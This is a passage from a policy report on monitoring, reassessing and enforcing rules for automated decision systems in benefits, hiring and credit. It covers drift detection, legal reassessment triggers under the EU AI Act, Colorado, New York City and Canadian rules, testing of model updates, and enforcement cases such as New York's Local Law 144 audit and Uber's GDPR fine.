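| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Eligible people who have stopped claiming |

None of the six categories is specifically about differences between groups, though a workshop participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others appears under large-scale impacts. An agency that used the categories as a checklist could therefore monitor a system's overall precision carefully and never break it down by group.

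Rao and colleagues separate gaps, which are areas that researchers have neglected, from barriers, which are known obstacles. For functionality, the gaps are a lack of tools for comparing models and uncertainty about how to set baselines and alarm limits. The barriers are the difficulty of detecting drift, the shortage of reliable ground truth and the work of tracking results over long periods. One paper in the review describes ground truth after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Human factors have the most gaps. For example, researchers know little about how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers.

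Other difficulties affect every kind of monitoring:

- Organisations have no trusted standards for methods and tools, and the right measure depends heavily on how they use the system.
- Developers, hosting companies and deployers each see only part of what happens.
- Logs can contain personal data that an organisation may not lawfully share.
- Monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire, while competition rewards companies for releasing products quickly.
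- Companies have little incentive to report their own failures.

Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers at the benefits agency reward high precision, staff can easily raise the threshold until the model flags only the 100 most obvious cases. Precision might rise to 70 per cent, but the model would catch 70 wrong claims a month instead of 200. The random sample of unflagged claims protects against this, because the missed errors would turn up there.

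The study is a good guide to what worries people who do this work, but it can't show how common any of the problems are. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, worked from notes rather than recordings, and did not measure whether any deployed system had got worse. The study also focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images. Judging whether a chatbot's answer was good is often harder than judging whether a claim was wrong, so an agency that scores claims has an easier task than many of the participants, and less excuse for not setting a baseline.

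Several of the study's open questions are organisational rather than technical. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Laws could settle some of these questions.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act puts the main monitoring duty on the developer of a high-risk system. The developer must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the act's requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The developer must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical file. Another article requires deployers to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and separate rules cover reporting serious incidents to regulators.

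The original act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, including a list of what the plan must contain, by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027. According to a recital in the amending regulation, the template is voluntary, and dropping the binding version lets developers adapt monitoring to their own organisations. Developers of hiring, credit and benefits systems will have three months between the guidance deadline and the start of the high-risk rules in December 2027.

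It is somewhat unclear when Article 72 takes effect. The amendments postponed the act's rules on classification and technical requirements, but Article 72 is in a different chapter. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, therefore treats the duty as having applied since August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the act, because the rules that make those products high-risk do not apply until August 2028.

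Article 72 requires the vendor of a tool like the retailer's to monitor it, but the recruiters' decisions and the records of who was hired belong to the vendor's customers. The article refers to data that deployers "may" provide. If only the large customers send data, the vendor could see good average results and miss that the tool has started to fail at one employer, just as pooled bias audits can hide one employer's results.

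In the United States, memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB) requires federal agencies that use high-impact AI to carry out testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", to find harm to performance, security or people's rights. The monitoring must be designed to detect changes in the system, in how the agency uses it and in the data, which covers both kinds of drift. The memo doesn't specify how many cases an agency should review or how often, but it requires each impact assessment to include a schedule for reassessment, so the agency must at least commit to an interval.

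Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, although the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable. This is a pity, because a pilot is the best time to establish a baseline. The duty also covers only AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. In August 2026 the federal government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs this extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows the advice could use a tool like the retailer's without this duty to check whether it has got worse, although its chief AI officer can still decide to treat the tool as high-impact.

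Banks have monitored their models under official guidance since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced the earlier version. The new guidance describes two activities that cover much of the benefits agency's plan. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example through back-testing, which means running the model on past cases with known results. If results stay outside limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance applies the same principles to models bought from vendors.

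But the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it would not cover a formula like Robodebt's. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew at the same time, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

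The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, which can differ from harm to applicants. Suppose a bank's model starts rejecting reliable borrowers from one region. The people it accepts keep repaying as before, so comparing predictions with repayments doesn't reveal the problem. The bank loses only a little business, while the rejected applicants are denied loans they would have repaid. Discrimination law may protect some of them, but someone has to notice the pattern of rejections first.

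| | AI Act, Article 72 | M-25-21 | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | Developers of high-risk systems | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Mainly large banks |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes, within the government | No |
| Method | Left to the developer; voluntary template due in 2027 | Testing and human review, where feasible | Suggests comparing outputs with outcomes |
| Sample size | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
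| Frequency | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no set interval | "Periodic", on the agency's own schedule | Depends on the model, its importance and new data |
| If performance falls | Corrective action where needed | Appropriate mitigation | Consider adjusting or rebuilding the model |

None of the three specifies a sample size or a fixed interval. The bank guidance, the only one that is not binding, gives the most detail about method.

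There are good reasons not to put numbers in a law. A rule that required 180 closed cases every quarter would be easy to meet for the benefits agency as a whole but impossible for its group with 40 flags a month. A law could instead require each organisation to state the smallest decline it intends to detect, how many cases it needs and how long they will take to collect, and a regulator could check the arithmetic in a few minutes. The agency, for example, would state that it can detect a ten-point fall in overall precision from 11 days of flags, but needs four and a half months of flags for some groups.

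Such a statement would also show which systems their deployers cannot monitor statistically. An employer that hires 15 people a year through a ranking tool would need 12 years to collect 181 outcomes. It would instead have to rely on the vendor's figures from other customers, or have someone regularly read a sample of the applications that the tool ranked low.

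## Deciding when a changed system must be assessed again

Drift makes a system worse without anyone changing it, but developers and deployers also change their systems deliberately. Impact assessments, bias audits and test results describe the version that was checked, and after enough updates they no longer describe the system in use. Repeating every check after every update would be excessive, since some updates only correct a spelling mistake on a screen. Each law therefore needs a rule for which changes require a new assessment.

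### How systems change and who notices

The table lists the main types of change, using the tool that picks claims for the benefits agency to investigate.

| Change | Example | Can the agency see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The vendor fits the model again using last year's investigations | Only if the vendor announces it or changes the version number |
| New threshold | The score that triggers a flag drops from 0.70 to 0.64 | Yes, if the agency sets it |
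| New data source | The tool starts using payroll records | Yes, if the agency supplies the records; perhaps not if the vendor buys them |
| New use | Officers use the score to decide whose payments to delay | Yes, but the vendor may not know |
| Replacement of the underlying model | The vendor swaps the language model that reads claimants' letters | Only if the vendor announces it |
| Continuous learning | The model adjusts itself after each closed case | It can know that the tool learns, but not what each adjustment did |

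The vendor may not know that the system has changed either. If it rents the language model from another company, that company can update the model without any change to the vendor's own code. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that the act largely does not specify how companies in such a chain should tell each other about modifications.

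CERRE also counts changes outside the model, such as new instructions to a language model, looser filters on its output and changes to human oversight. If the agency halves the time investigators have for each case, it changes how the system treats people even though the software stays the same.

### The four legal triggers

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system. Its developer must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements. According to CERRE, a change is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the developer assessed the system. The act's preamble is slightly broader. The passage reproduced on the European Commission's page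 *Recital 128* treats a change that "may affect" compliance as substantial, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

The act exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's page *Article 43*, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. This exemption may not cover a vendor that retrains its model by hand every six months, but the vendor can argue that the definition of a substantial modification already excludes any change it planned. The July 2026 amendments changed neither provision.

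Colorado's act does not require an assessment, so changing a system does not trigger a new one, but the developer must tell deployers about two kinds of change. The Colorado General Assembly defined the first, an "intentional and substantial modification", as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A company that brings a previously uncovered system under the act by making such a change takes on a developer's duties. The second, a "material update", is any new version, including new default settings, that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance, even if its use stays the same. Bug fixes and maintenance count only if they have that kind of effect.

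New York City requires a bias audit every year, whether or not the tool has changed. Because the law requires an audit of "such tool", a rejected applicant could argue that a tool with a new model is no longer the one the auditor examined. But the law's definitions do not specify when an updated tool becomes a different tool.

Canadian departments must update their impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists upgraded analytical capabilities, a different population of clients and use for another service as examples of such changes. It does not count security patches, routine maintenance, a move to another host, or retraining that has no significant effect on how the system functions.

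### One model swap under the four rules

Suppose the benefits tool uses a language model to extract information from claimants' letters and payslips, and this information helps determine the score. The vendor then replaces the language model with a newer one. The tool's purpose, data and threshold stay the same, but it now flags 700 claims a month instead of 500.

| Rule | Does the swap trigger it? | What follows |
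|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably, unless the vendor planned the swap in its first assessment | The vendor repeats its own conformity assessment |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | It is a material update, but not an intentional and substantial modification | The vendor notifies the agency |
| New York City | No | Nothing until the next yearly audit, and the law covers only hiring and promotion |
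| Canada | Probably, as a change in analytical functioning | The department updates and publishes its impact assessment |

The EU result is the least certain, and CERRE uses a similar swap in a hiring tool as an example of an ambiguous case. The vendor could argue that the act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a figure, and that the tool's accuracy is still appropriate. That argument fails if the vendor's instructions promise 40 per cent precision and the new version achieves 31, because the documentation is then wrong. The vendor could also argue that its first assessment mentioned future model upgrades, but if that were enough, every vendor would mention them. The preamble's exemption for learning systems covers only changes that the developer has both planned and assessed, and nobody can assess a language model that does not yet exist. But a developer could set limits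 in advance that any future model must meet.

Even a clear trigger for reassessment has modest consequences in the EU. For tools used in benefits, hiring and credit, the developer carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. CERRE adds that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

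The swap matters more if the tool was on the market before 2 December 2027, because a significant design change ends the grace period for older systems. A swap in 2028 could bring the tool under the high-risk duties for the first time, well before the August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The vendor would have a reason to call the swap minor or to put off a useful improvement. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation is unclear about how big the change has to be. One sentence says the grace period lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but another says only a "significant change" ends it.

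In Colorado, the agency would at least get a notice, unless the tool falls under the exclusion for fraud prevention. The vendor may post details of the update in public release notes, as long as it tells each deployer directly that the notes exist. In Canada, the updated tool might receive the same impact score as before, since it still makes the same kind of decision with the same data. Officials would still have to look at the system again, because the current directive requires them to "review, approve and update" the published assessment, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's summary.

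New York's rule would be weak here even if the tool ranked job applicants. If the vendor swaps the model a month after the audit, the employer can use the new version for 11 months before anyone has to test it. The next audit may combine results from both versions. Suppose that in the nine months before a swap a tool selects 450 of 900 men and 405 of 900 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. In the three months afterwards it selects 150 of 300 men and 90 of 300 women, a ratio of 0.6. An audit of the whole year would report 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold, although the ratio for the version still in use is well below it.

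None of the four rules depends on how many people a change affects. If the agency had lowered its own threshold until the tool flagged 700 claims, 200 more people a month would face an investigation, just as they do after the swap. But the vendor would have no new release to announce in Colorado, and Canada's published examples do not mention thresholds. CERRE leaves open whether an employer substantially modifies the system by lowering a shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.

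### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method of approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

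In December 2024, the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for devices with AI, such as software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The guidance divides each plan into three parts.

- The description of modifications lists specific changes. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software so that it also works with scans from two more makes of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version. It might require 2,000 scans that the software has never seen, with three radiologists supplying the correct answers, and a detection rate of at least 92 per cent on every make of scanner.
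- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For instance, retraining for the new scanners could make the software worse on the old ones.

If a retrained version detects only 90 per cent of bleeds on one scanner, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The plan also does not cover a new purpose, such as finding tumours. It does not cover lowering the pass mark either, because that changes the plan itself and will generally need the FDA's approval. Most AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised have no such plan, partly because many were on the market before the 2022 law.

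The benefits tool could have a similar plan. The vendor would be free to replace the language model as long as the new version changed the result for no more than 5 per cent of a fixed set of old claims and flagged no more correct claims than before. A new data source, a new use or a change to those limits would need a full assessment.

The FDA's approach has two advantages that a benefits agency would lack. Specialists outside the company examine the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas a vendor under the AI Act would approve its own plan. Radiologists can also usually agree whether a scan shows bleeding, while the agency knows the right answer only for claims it has investigated. An agency could partly make up for the lack of outside review by writing the limits into its contract and running the tests itself.

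### What updates do to identical inputs

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time, and the June version 51 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 got better at the same task over the same period. Developers who had built a product on "GPT-4" without specifying a version could have seen its answers change even if they had changed nothing themselves.

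Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that these results showed a change in the model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Every number in the first published test was prime, and the June version had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". Their criticism of headlines about GPT-4 getting worse is fair, but a model that changes its default answer on doubtful payslips will flag different benefits claimants, however capable it is.

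An update that improves average accuracy can also introduce new errors. In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon studied image classifiers and called cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong "negative flips". Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple found the same problem in language models in 2024. They trained a small add-on that reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent when Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. Neither study tested decisions about benefits or jobs, and the models are now old, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much a current update would change. But the studies do show that an agency can't tell from a vendor's claim of higher overall accuracy which claimants will get a different result.

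### Testing a new version before using it

The agency can find that out itself if it controls when the new version takes over. It should therefore ask the vendor to pin the version, which means keeping the tool on one named version of every model until the agency agrees to a change. Companies that rent out language models commonly offer dated versions for this purpose but eventually retire them, so pinning gives the agency time to test only until then.

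Canada's directive went further in its 2023 text, in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of proprietary components, and to keep the right to test them in an audit or court case. This works for software that a vendor can deliver as a copy, but a department that rents a large language model over the internet will rarely be able to get one.

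Next, the agency runs both versions on a fixed set of old claims whose right answers it knows. Nine months of random checks, at 100 a month, would supply 900 claims that the old version did not flag. Adding 100 flagged claims would match the mix in the agency's ordinary work. The results might look like this.

| Result | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag it | 32 | 43 | 75 |
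| Only the old version flags it | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Only the new version flags it | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Neither flags it | 6 | 829 | 835 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The old version flags 100 claims and the new one 140, which matches the rise from 500 to 700 a month. But 90 claims get a different result, because the new version flags 65 claims that the old one did not and drops 25 that it did. At 5,000 claims a month, the new version would catch 220 wrong claims instead of 200 and lead to needless investigations of 480 people instead of 300.

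The test set is large enough to show that the new version flags more correct claims, but not that it catches more wrong ones. McNemar's test compares the versions using only the claims on which they disagree. They disagree on 70 correct claims, and the new version flags 53 of them. If both versions were equally likely to flag a correct claim, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. They also disagree on 20 wrong claims, of which the new version catches 12. If both were equally likely to catch a wrong claim, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time.

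The agency would have this answer within hours, because investigators closed the cases long ago. If it waited for outcomes after the swap, the investigations would take about two months.

Before rejecting the new version, the agency should raise the new version's threshold until it also flags 100 of the 1,000 claims. The new language model may lead to higher scores for everyone, in which case the fault is in the threshold. The agency should also run the old version twice on the same claims. Language models can give different answers to the same input even without an update, so if ten results change between the two runs, the swap did not cause all 90 differences.

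A fixed test set goes out of date when benefit rules change, and it may contain very few people from small groups. The vendor should not see the test set, because its engineers may then tune the next version to those 1,000 claims.

If the new version passes, the agency can run both versions on incoming claims for two weeks while acting only on the old version's output. At the rate in the table, they would disagree on about 225 of 2,500 claims, and an officer could read 50 of those to see why. This would reveal problems that don't appear in old claims, such as a new payslip format that one version misreads.

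The next step is a staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of claims, for example a tenth. At that scale it would flag 70 claims a month, so the agency would need more than two and a half months to collect the 181 flags required to detect a ten-point fall in precision. The stage is more useful for finding practical faults, such as letters that give the wrong reason. One reason to keep it short is that two people with identical claims may be treated differently depending on which version scored them.

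The law treats trying a new version on some users differently from running it in parallel with the old one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counts a small pilot as real use if its results contribute to decisions about some clients, but excludes tests whose results do not. In the EU, CERRE notes that trying an updated version on some users of an existing system could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it is deployment and the modification is substantial, the developer needs a new conformity assessment first. The EU AI Act also allows supervised testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, with a registered plan and participants' informed consent. Running the versions in parallel avoids most of this difficulty because the new scores affect nobody.

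The last safeguard is rollback to the old version. This requires the vendor to keep that version running for some months and an official who can order the switch the same day. Rollback does not help people the new version has already flagged, so the agency should rescore their claims with the old version and drop any investigation based only on the new version's flag.

### Limits on small changes

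If the law required reassessment after minor changes, it would produce more assessments than anyone could carry out properly. If a vendor releases an update every two weeks and each assessment takes a specialist three weeks, one product needs 78 weeks of work a year. Vendors would respond by releasing fewer updates, including fixes for errors such as counting wages twice. For this reason, the think tank CERRE wants routine changes to stay outside the EU's trigger for reassessment. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper and would benefit from that interpretation, but the argument also applies to small vendors.

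A high trigger lets a system change a great deal in small steps without being assessed again. Suppose each update raises the number of flagged claims by 4 per cent, and the law requires a new assessment only when an update raises it by more than 10 per cent. After nine updates the tool flags 712 claims a month instead of 500, a bigger increase than the model swap caused, but none of the updates requires a new assessment.

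CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, while weighing the extra burden on companies. New York's yearly audit already does something like this, since it takes place however small the changes have been. But a scheduled check can come many months late, and an auditor who sees only the latest year's selection rates may not notice how much the tool has changed since it was audited three years ago.

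It would be better to compare each new version with the last fully assessed one than with its immediate predecessor. In the example, the tool would then exceed the 10 per cent limit at the third update, when it flags 562 claims. The comparison can run automatically on the fixed test set, so it takes little work even every two weeks, and specialists need to look only at versions that exceed the limit. The limit should cover the share of individual results that change as well as the total, because a new version could still flag 500 claims a month but pick 200 different people.

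Such a test would not replace triggers based on use, because its results would stay the same if officers started using the score to delay payments. Whoever sets the limit also needs some independence from the vendor, which would otherwise choose a limit it can meet.

A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program on newer patients, within a plan approved in advance, and its accuracy improves. The second program is still set up for the old scale, so its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. No trigger that covers one system at a time would require a new assessment. Only the hospital can see both programs, and it would have to retest the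 alarms whenever the risk score changes.

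## How violations are found, proved and penalised

A vendor that passes off a major update as a minor one faces a penalty only if someone finds out. Usually an affected person has to notice that something is wrong and complain to the office that enforces the rule. That office then has to obtain evidence, prove a breach and impose a penalty large enough to matter. A case can fail at any of these steps, and failures at the early steps hide problems at the later ones. An agency that receives no complaints, for example, never learns whether it could have proved a breach.

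The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144. The state comptroller's auditors examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Their December 2025 report called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Why so few applicants complained

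The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe the number as "very few", and a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts it at two in two years. Applicants often do not know that AI tools are screening them, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller's newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), which reprinted DiNapoli's findings, so the low number may not mean that employers were obeying the law. To address this, the law requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool, but if an employer sends no notice, applicants lose their best chance of discovering the violation.

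Applicants who did suspect something would probably have called 311, the city's general helpline. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls about hiring tools reached the department. With so few calls, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent, but even 57 per cent would be poor for a system that depends on complaints. Timko and Schmidt also report that the helpline told one tester to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Staff did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the department's website did not explain how to file one.

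Suppose employers use software to screen 10,000 applicants without telling them. If 5 per cent suspect this and 2 per cent of those call 311, the city gets 10 calls. Because 75 per cent of calls don't get through to the department, it receives only two or three. Fixing the helpline would raise that to 10. If instead every applicant knew about the software and 2 per cent called, 50 complaints would get through on the old helpline. All these figures except the 75 per cent are invented, but the example suggests that most complaints may be lost before anyone calls, even though the helpline is much the easiest thing to fix.

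### The same 32 companies, checked twice

The department can also investigate without a complaint, and it reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies, finding one problem. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department would still have had to prove the violations, and some companies may account for more than one, so it does not follow that half the companies broke the law.

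How the department judged possible violations explains much of the difference. It had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when the city passed it.

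The 32 companies were also the easiest to check, because their names came from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had found their audits online. Neither review could establish whether employers that had published nothing were complying. The department would have to ask those employers directly. Nobody has yet estimated what share of all employers use a covered tool without an audit, but a random survey could provide an estimate. If the department asked 100 randomly chosen employers and 20 were doing so, it could estimate the share at between 13 and 29 per cent.

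### The city's response

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better training and tracking, more help from the technology office, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, so its belief that most employers comply remains largely untested.

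Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, it has a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in an autumn speech that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

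No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public. However, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has shown that it can contact a whole industry quickly. In February 2026 it carried out inspections across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in a campaign against predatory practices, according to its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). It could send a similar letter about Local Law 144, asking each agency whether it ranks candidates with software and, if so, requesting the latest bias audit.

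### What a violation costs in New York

New York City set the fine at up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day on which an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so the total depends on how many days the tool is used.

| Use of an unaudited tool over a year | Days | Lowest total after the first day | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
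| Every day | 365 | $182,000 | $546,500 |
| One day a week | 52 | $25,500 | $77,000 |
| One day a month | 12 | $5,500 | $17,000 |

An employer could hold its applications and score them all on the first of the month, which would cut the maximum fine by 97 per cent even though every applicant would still be scored. Fines for missing notices partly close this loophole, because failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation. If the retailer leaves 500 applicants uninformed and each counts separately, it could owe up to another $750,000.

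An employer with a bad audit will compare these sums with the cost of publishing it. Suppose the retailer's audit shows an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, and its lawyers think publication would add five percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million. The expected cost of publishing is then $250,000. Leaving notices aside, withholding the audit is cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine for daily use is at least 46 per cent. For an employer that runs the tool once a month, withholding is cheaper even if a fine is certain.

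The lawsuit figures are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. If the chance of a fine is 1 per cent, the maximum fine would have to be $25 million to match an expected cost of $250,000. Detecting more violations is more realistic than raising the maximum fine 46-fold. The law's supporters want the retailer to fix the tool or stop using it, but it has little reason to pay for either while withholding costs almost nothing.

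Complaints about the discrimination itself go to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DiNapoli's office found in another audit that the commission had let some housing cases sit for years.

### Colorado's 60 days to correct a violation

Colorado's SB 26-189 has larger fines but gives companies a way to avoid them. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and each violation carries a fine of up to $20,000, according to the National Law Review. If the retailer rejects 400 applicants in Colorado without sending the required explanations, and each missing letter counts as a violation, the fines could total up to $8 million.

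Until 2030, however, before suing over a violation that can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to correct it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The retailer could send its 400 letters on day 59 and pay no penalty, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

A cure period makes some sense for a law whose detailed rules may be only days old when it takes effect. A late letter to an applicant also helps them more than a fine the state collects after three years of litigation. But an employer that waits for the attorney general's notice before complying pays no more in fines than one that complied from the start, and it saves the cost of complying in the meantime. By the time the notice arrives, the job has usually gone to someone else. The attorney general could reasonably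 argue that a letter alone then cures nothing, and that the employer should also offer a human review and consider the applicant for its next vacancy.

In a cover letter to the October draft rules, the attorney general's department made a further, informal concession, writing that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that the statement is not binding and does not define those words, and wants the policy written into the rules. He also wants "knowing" and "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected violations. Companies cannot plan around an undefined phrase, but with a binding promise, careless employers would know how much they could safely ignore. The policy also seems badly suited to the self-classification problem, since an employer that sincerely but wrongly decides its tool is out of scope has done nothing egregious or intentional.

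From January 2028, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on enforcement actions, cure periods offered and unmet, and violations that companies could not cure, according to the CITI Program, a training provider. If companies met 48 of 50 cure periods, that would be encouraging about those 50 cases, but readers would also need to know how many companies the attorney general had checked to judge whether others had undetected violations.

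The maximum penalties in the EU are far higher.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Guaranteed chance to correct a breach first | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | City consumer and worker protection department | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones | No | Preserves whatever rights people already have |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | State attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030, with exceptions | Only under other laws |
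| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No | Yes, including for compensation |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Market surveillance authorities, mainly | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | No | No right to compensation in the act itself |

### How Uber came to be fined €825 million

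In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend or remove drivers. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers with the French data protection authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and CNIL helped to examine the evidence (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

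The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. No person took part in these decisions, which cut off the drivers' income from the platform. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The violations took place from 2018 to 2022 and have since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

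Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published a total.

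The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine was 1.85 per cent of that, or about a week's revenue. New York's maximum penalty for using an unaudited tool for a year equals less than six minutes of Uber's revenue.

Several things made this case easier than a typical hiring case. A driver whose account stops working notices at once, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. An organisation with lawyers gathered the complaints, so no driver had to work out which country's regulator was responsible. Under Article 22, the authority had to prove only that the decisions were significant and that no person had taken part, not that the software had misjudged anyone.

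Even so, the fine came six years after the complaint and may be overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Uber is still contesting two earlier fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that arose from the same drivers' complaint. The new fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

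### American settlements

US agencies have had some success with older laws that never mention automated decisions. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, which hired US-based tutors to teach English online to students in China. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth, and was offered an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to the more than 200 rejected applicants, an average of about $1,800 each.

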